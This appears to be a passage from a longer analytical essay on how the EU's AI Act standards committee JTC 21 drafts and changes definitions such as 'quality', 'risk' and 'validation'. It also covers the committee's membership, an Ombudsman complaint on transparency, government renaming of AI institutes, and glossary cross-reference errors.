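In JTC 21, experts appointed by national standards bodies draft definitions and argue over the wording in working groups. The national bodies, not the experts, vote on the finished draft, and CEN-CENELEC counts the votes twice, once by country and once weighted by population. prEN 18286 failed both counts in its enquiry, which closed in January 2026. It also drew 1,288 comments, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The committee planned a five-day meeting in March for members who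 disputed the editor's replies. If every comment had come up, each would have had less than two minutes, so a small edit to a glossary can easily pass with little discussion.

### Who sits on JTC 21

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates lobbying in Brussels, tried to find out who the experts work for. In its sample, 23 people (16%) came from academia and 13 (9%) from civil society, according to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*. The European Commission instead cites the committee's own survey from spring 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

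Both counts can be right because they use different categories. A self-employed consultant who advises two software companies could call herself independent, while the Observatory wants consultants to name their clients. Also, only 146 of the 195 eligible people answered the survey. If 74 of them belonged to the four non-industry groups, those groups' share of the whole committee could be anywhere from 38% to 63%, depending on how many of the other 49 people belonged to them.

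Headcounts are a poor measure of influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk management and quality management. ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in every working group. According to the Commission, ECOS, an environmental coalition, seems to follow the work without joining the technical discussions. ECOS was the organisation most likely to object when JTC 21 dropped environmental damage from its definition of harm, although the wording of Article 9 is enough to explain that decision.

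The EU pays for some of this participation. ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year, ECOS €833,000 and the trade union confederation ETUC €366,000 for all their work on standards, not just AI. The Commission concedes that these groups still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

### The complaint to the Ombudsman

In July 2025, the Observatory complained about the Commission to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The complaint relied on two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in disclosing such standards. The Observatory concluded that the drafting should be open too. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their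 clients, open the minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September. Anjinho (2025) sent the Commission a list of questions and asked to inspect its documents.

The Commission accepted that it has to monitor the work closely. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards. But the Commission rejected most of the demands for openness. It argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the 2024 ruling doesn't apply to drafts, minutes or experts' contributions, and that disclosing them would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. The Commission didn't have a list of the experts' employers, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each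 person.

The Observatory had suggested rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would exclude the companies that build AI and deprive the committee of their technical knowledge. That is a good reason not to ban industry experts, but a weak objection to disclosure, since they could keep their seats while the public learned who employs them. On disclosure, the Commission added only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model. Standards bodies sell standards, and publishing a list of members' employers is unlikely to reduce those sales much.

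Anjinho decided the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records that she found no maladministration and judged the Commission's review of finished standards to be meaningful. She also suggested ways to make the standards bodies more transparent. Lawmakers could turn some of these suggestions into duties, because the Commission has proposed replacing the 2012 regulation on standardisation (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*).

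One of the Commission's arguments is already weaker. When the Commission replied in February 2026, the Official Journal hadn't cited any standard for the AI Act. EN 18286 has since become the first, and by the Commission's own reasoning, its text is now part of EU law and the Commission has to disclose it. The minutes are still confidential, so readers can see that the committee changed a definition, but not who wanted the change or why.

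Although the Commission can't draft definitions, it can reject them, and so it made the decisive choice about "risk", the most important term in the glossary. It examined whether ISO/IEC 42001 could serve as the quality management standard for the AI Act and ruled it unsuitable, partly because of "foundational differences" over the concept of risk. JTC 21 then had to write its own standard.

### What happened to "quality"

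ISO 9000 (2015) defines quality as the degree to which an object's inherent characteristics fulfil requirements. CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18286 defines it as a "set of characteristics of an object that fulfils regulatory requirements". The committee added "regulatory", which excludes customers' wishes, and deleted "degree" and "inherent".

ISO 9000 defines quality as a matter of degree, but under the draft a set of characteristics either fulfils the requirements or doesn't. Suppose two recruitment programs each screen 50,000 applicants a year, and both meet the legal requirements. One wrongly rejects 2% of applicants and the other 0.5%, a difference of 750 people. The second program has higher quality under ISO 9000, but the draft's definition doesn't distinguish between them. The draft also defines a "quality objective" as a goal for meeting regulatory requirements, so an auditor couldn't use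 it to make the first company aim for 0.5%. She would have to rely on the separate duty to reduce risks.

The word "inherent" matters less. ISO 9000 uses it to exclude assigned characteristics, such as an object's price. Deleting it makes sense because many duties under the AI Act concern things a provider attaches to a system, such as instructions and labels.

There is a good case for the narrower definition. Following a harmonised standard gives a company a legal advantage, and a private committee shouldn't be able to require more for that advantage than the law does. The Commission's checklist for harmonised standards includes coherence with EU legislation. The draft also discloses in a note that its concept of quality differs from the one in ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management. But a hospital or employer that buys a certified product will probably never see the note,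 and may take "quality management" to mean that the product is good, when the certificate only covers whether it is legal.

The published standard almost certainly kept the link to regulation. Naderi and colleagues worked from a later draft, and their warning that certified "quality" could become an empty statement makes sense only if "quality" still means meeting regulatory requirements. The title still ends in "for EU AI Act regulatory purposes". The scope in CEN's catalogue now mainly addresses providers of high-risk systems, which ties the standard more closely to the Act. It is less certain whether the committee restored "degree", because the title and scope could read the same either way.

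### When governments change the words

Governments also change the vocabulary of AI, often with more publicity. One way to judge such a change is to check whether an auditor could still write a finding that she could have written before it.

In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the US Department of Commerce turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. Neither body certifies products, so removing "safety" from their names did not eliminate any findings.

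Britain's change of focus could still affect audits indirectly. prEN 18228 requires providers to consider the state of the art, which depends on generally accepted good practice. If public institutes publish fewer methods for testing bias, good practice will develop more slowly, and auditors will have less to compare a company's tests against.

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further by recommending that NIST revise its AI Risk Management Framework, which companies use, to eliminate references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The framework's first version prioritizes diversity, equity and inclusion in the workforce that manages AI risks and recommends that a diverse team make decisions about those risks. A July 2024 companion document on generative AI lists "information integrity" among its twelve risks. If NIST deleted these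 passages, a company that uses the documents as a checklist would have fewer items to check.

Although the framework is voluntary, some laws refer to it. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company that finds its own violation through an internal review can have a defence if it substantially complies with the most recent version of the generative AI document. Because the law refers to the most recent version, NIST can change what a company has to show by editing the document, without a vote in the Texas legislature.

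Some of NIST's later publications suggest that work on a topic can continue after its name is dropped. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It measured, among other things, how often the models repeated inaccurate and misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party, which most people would call a test for misinformation. In December 2025, NIST also published a preliminary draft of a cybersecurity profile for AI, which is part of its security framework.

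The executive order of 29 September 2026 is the clearest example of a change in name only. It told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" but did not change the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November. An agency that has to list its AI systems must therefore list the same ones as before. The new name is confusing because researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that far surpasses the best human experts, while a government spam filter could count as Super Intelligence under the order.

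| Change | What changed | Effect on an audit |
|---|---|---|
| British institute (February 2025) | its name and focus | none directly, though test methods for bias may develop more slowly |
| American institute (June 2025) | its name and mission | none directly |
| AI Action Plan (July 2025) | the recommended content of NIST's framework | items disappear from a voluntary checklist if NIST deletes them |
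| "Super Intelligence" order (September 2026) | the name for AI | none while the legal definition stays the same |
| "Quality" in prEN 18286 (October 2025) | a definition that requirements rely on | a company can't fail for doing only what the law requires |

The last change got the least attention of the five, and it has the most direct effect on what an auditor can write.

### The case for one vocabulary

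Because so many meanings are in use, a glossary shared across fields would save work for companies that follow several standards. Ten standards with separate glossaries form 45 pairs, and a company that follows all ten may have to reconcile the wording of each pair. With a common glossary, it needs only ten comparisons, one between each standard and the glossary.

A shared vocabulary also lets companies reuse evidence. A chip maker can develop a processor to ASIL B under ISO 26262 before knowing which car it will go into. The chip maker states its assumptions about the car, and each manufacturer checks whether they hold. Twenty manufacturers can then rely on the same analysis, because "fault", "failure" and "ASIL B" mean the same to all of them. If each had its own definition of failure, the chip maker might have to repeat the analysis 20 times, which a small company probably couldn't afford.

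Shared definitions also make audits easier to compare. If two providers report no unacceptable remaining risks, a hospital can't compare the reports unless "risk" covers the same losses in both. A regulator needs the same consistency to tell whether an industry is getting safer.

Shared definitions also make trade easier. The World Trade Organization's rules on technical barriers encourage countries to base their regulations on international standards, so that manufacturers don't need a different product and test for every market. Europe's departures from the international wording on "risk" and "quality" already create extra work for companies with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. If every large market did the same, companies with the biggest legal departments would cope best.

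Part of the case for sharing definitions is that narrow ones let specialists divide the work. Calculating how often a chip breaks, looking for confusing shadows, and judging discrimination in hiring require different skills. A document that covered all three in equal depth would be very long, and no single team could apply it well. Narrow terms let each group write requirements precise enough for an auditor to check. Functional safety has made cars and chemical plants safer by concentrating on one kind of danger.

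### Who checks that the parts add up

The division of labour works only if someone makes sure that the parts cover the whole. For the AI Act, this is checked in several ways. JTC 21 has a "Technical Coherence Forum" and has written a technical report on how its standards fit together. Each draft harmonised standard has an annex relating it to the legal requirements it aims to cover. The Commission reviewed the whole set in February 2025 and found problems, including with how the drafts interact.

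Outside the AI Act, the answer is much less clear. Suppose the software in the cart that carries linen through a hospital mistakes a glass door for an open corridor, and the cart breaks the glass and injures a nurse. The functional safety assessor had found no failure, because every part worked as specified. The security assessor had looked for attackers and found none. ISO 21448 covers this kind of weakness, but only in road vehicles. If the cart isn't a high-risk AI system, the manufacturer has no duty to follow prEN 18228 either, so three specialists could each have done careful work without having to consider the door.

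EU machinery law requires the manufacturer to assess the risks of the complete machine, so the gap is not a legal one. But the manufacturer also has to pay for any problems it finds, and the specialists' certificates make it easier to assume that nothing is missing.

A safety case for the whole product would help, because whoever writes it has to argue that the cart is safe, not just that each standard was followed. A rule about exclusions would take less work. If an engineer noticed a danger that a standard's definition excludes, she would have to record it anyway and name the document that covers it. She would find no such document for the glass door, and an auditor could ask about the blank entry.

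### Labels and crosswalks

The simplest remedy for a word with two meanings is to label each meaning with its field, as TR 5469 does for "risk". prEN 18286 does the same for "performance", defining it as a measurable result for a quality management system and as the ability to achieve the intended purpose for an AI system.

The labels help only if the rest of the text makes clear which entry applies. The October 2025 draft defines "continual improvement" as a recurring activity to enhance performance, but the entry number it gives after "performance" is the one for "systematic", not for either meaning of "performance". The definition could therefore mean improving a company's management, perhaps by answering complaints faster, or improving the AI. The first is more likely because the definition comes from ISO's template for management systems, but a reader has to know the template to work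 that out.

prEN 18286 also has two crosswalks, for ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001. They save a certified company a lot of searching, but they have the same weakness as NIST's. A company that moves its ISO 9001 procedures across by following the table would bring along a concept of quality based on customers. A third column for words that change their meaning would make the tables much more useful.

NIST's glossary, *The Language of Trustworthy AI* (2023), collects definitions from many sources and often lists several for one term without choosing between them. This reflects the disagreement honestly and is very helpful to colleagues who mean different things by "risk". But the glossary can't settle what a term means in an audit, because a company could pick whichever definition suited it.

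### Vocabularies that software can read

Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis (2023), in *To Be High-Risk, or Not To Be*, presented VAIR, a vocabulary of AI risks that software can process. Each term has its own identifier and explicit links to other terms. They also reduced the Act's list of high-risk uses to combinations of domain, purpose, capability, user and person affected. For the retailer's screening tool, these would be employment, selecting applicants, ranking, the employer and the applicant. A program can compare this combination with the list and report a match.

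The result depends on what the company enters. If it describes the purpose as "sorting text", the program may find no match. Another problem is that the ontology (a formal map of concepts and their relations) behind VAIR draws on both the AI Act and ISO's risk management standards, which define risk differently. A computer can process the combination even if the two definitions are incompatible.

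Software is much better at checking cross-references. Besides "continual improvement", three other entries in the October draft contain a wrong number. The entry for "policy" refers to top management but gives the number for "quality objective", and "intended purpose" refers to the organisation but gives the number for "procedure". The definition of quality refers to regulatory requirements but gives the number for "scope". A reader who followed that number would find scope defined as the set of AI systems covered by a quality management system, which leads back to "quality". People can see what the drafters meant, but a program that relied on the numbers would look up the wrong entries. A simple script would have found all four errors before the enquiry.

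### Testing a definition with cases

A script cannot check whether a definition with perfect cross-references makes sense. Someone has to take the definition literally and test it on cases, as philosophers do with concepts such as knowledge. Peter Ladkin, a system safety specialist with a background in logic, has applied this kind of conceptual analysis to electrotechnical definitions.

The entry for "validation" in prEN 18286 is an example of what the method can find. The draft defines verification as confirmation, through objective evidence, that specified requirements have been met, and validation as "verification where the specified requirements are adequate for an intended purpose". At first sight, this matches the usual distinction between building a product correctly and building the right product.

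The pedestrian detector met its 99% target but missed the man in the carnival costume. The manufacturer's test verified that the detector met the requirement, but the requirement was inadequate. The definition therefore implies that the manufacturer has not validated the detector, which seems right.

Now suppose a second manufacturer's requirement happens to be adequate. It runs the same test, gets the same result, and also never asks whether 99% is enough. By the definition, it has validated its detector. Both manufacturers did the same work and have the same evidence, but the second was lucky. The definition makes validation depend on whether the requirements *are* adequate, not on whether anyone has checked.

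Under this definition, objective evidence has to show only that the product met the requirements. A company could therefore answer an auditor's request for proof of validation with a test report and an unsupported statement that the requirements were adequate, unless another clause requires more.

The wording comes from ISO/IEC Guide 99, a vocabulary for the science of measurement, and JTC 21 kept the guide's example, which is about measuring nitrogen in human serum. Changing a few words would fix the definition. If validation were "confirmation, through objective evidence, that the specified requirements are adequate for an intended purpose", the detector's manufacturer would have to show why missing a pedestrian in one frame out of 100 was acceptable, and might also be asked which frames those were.
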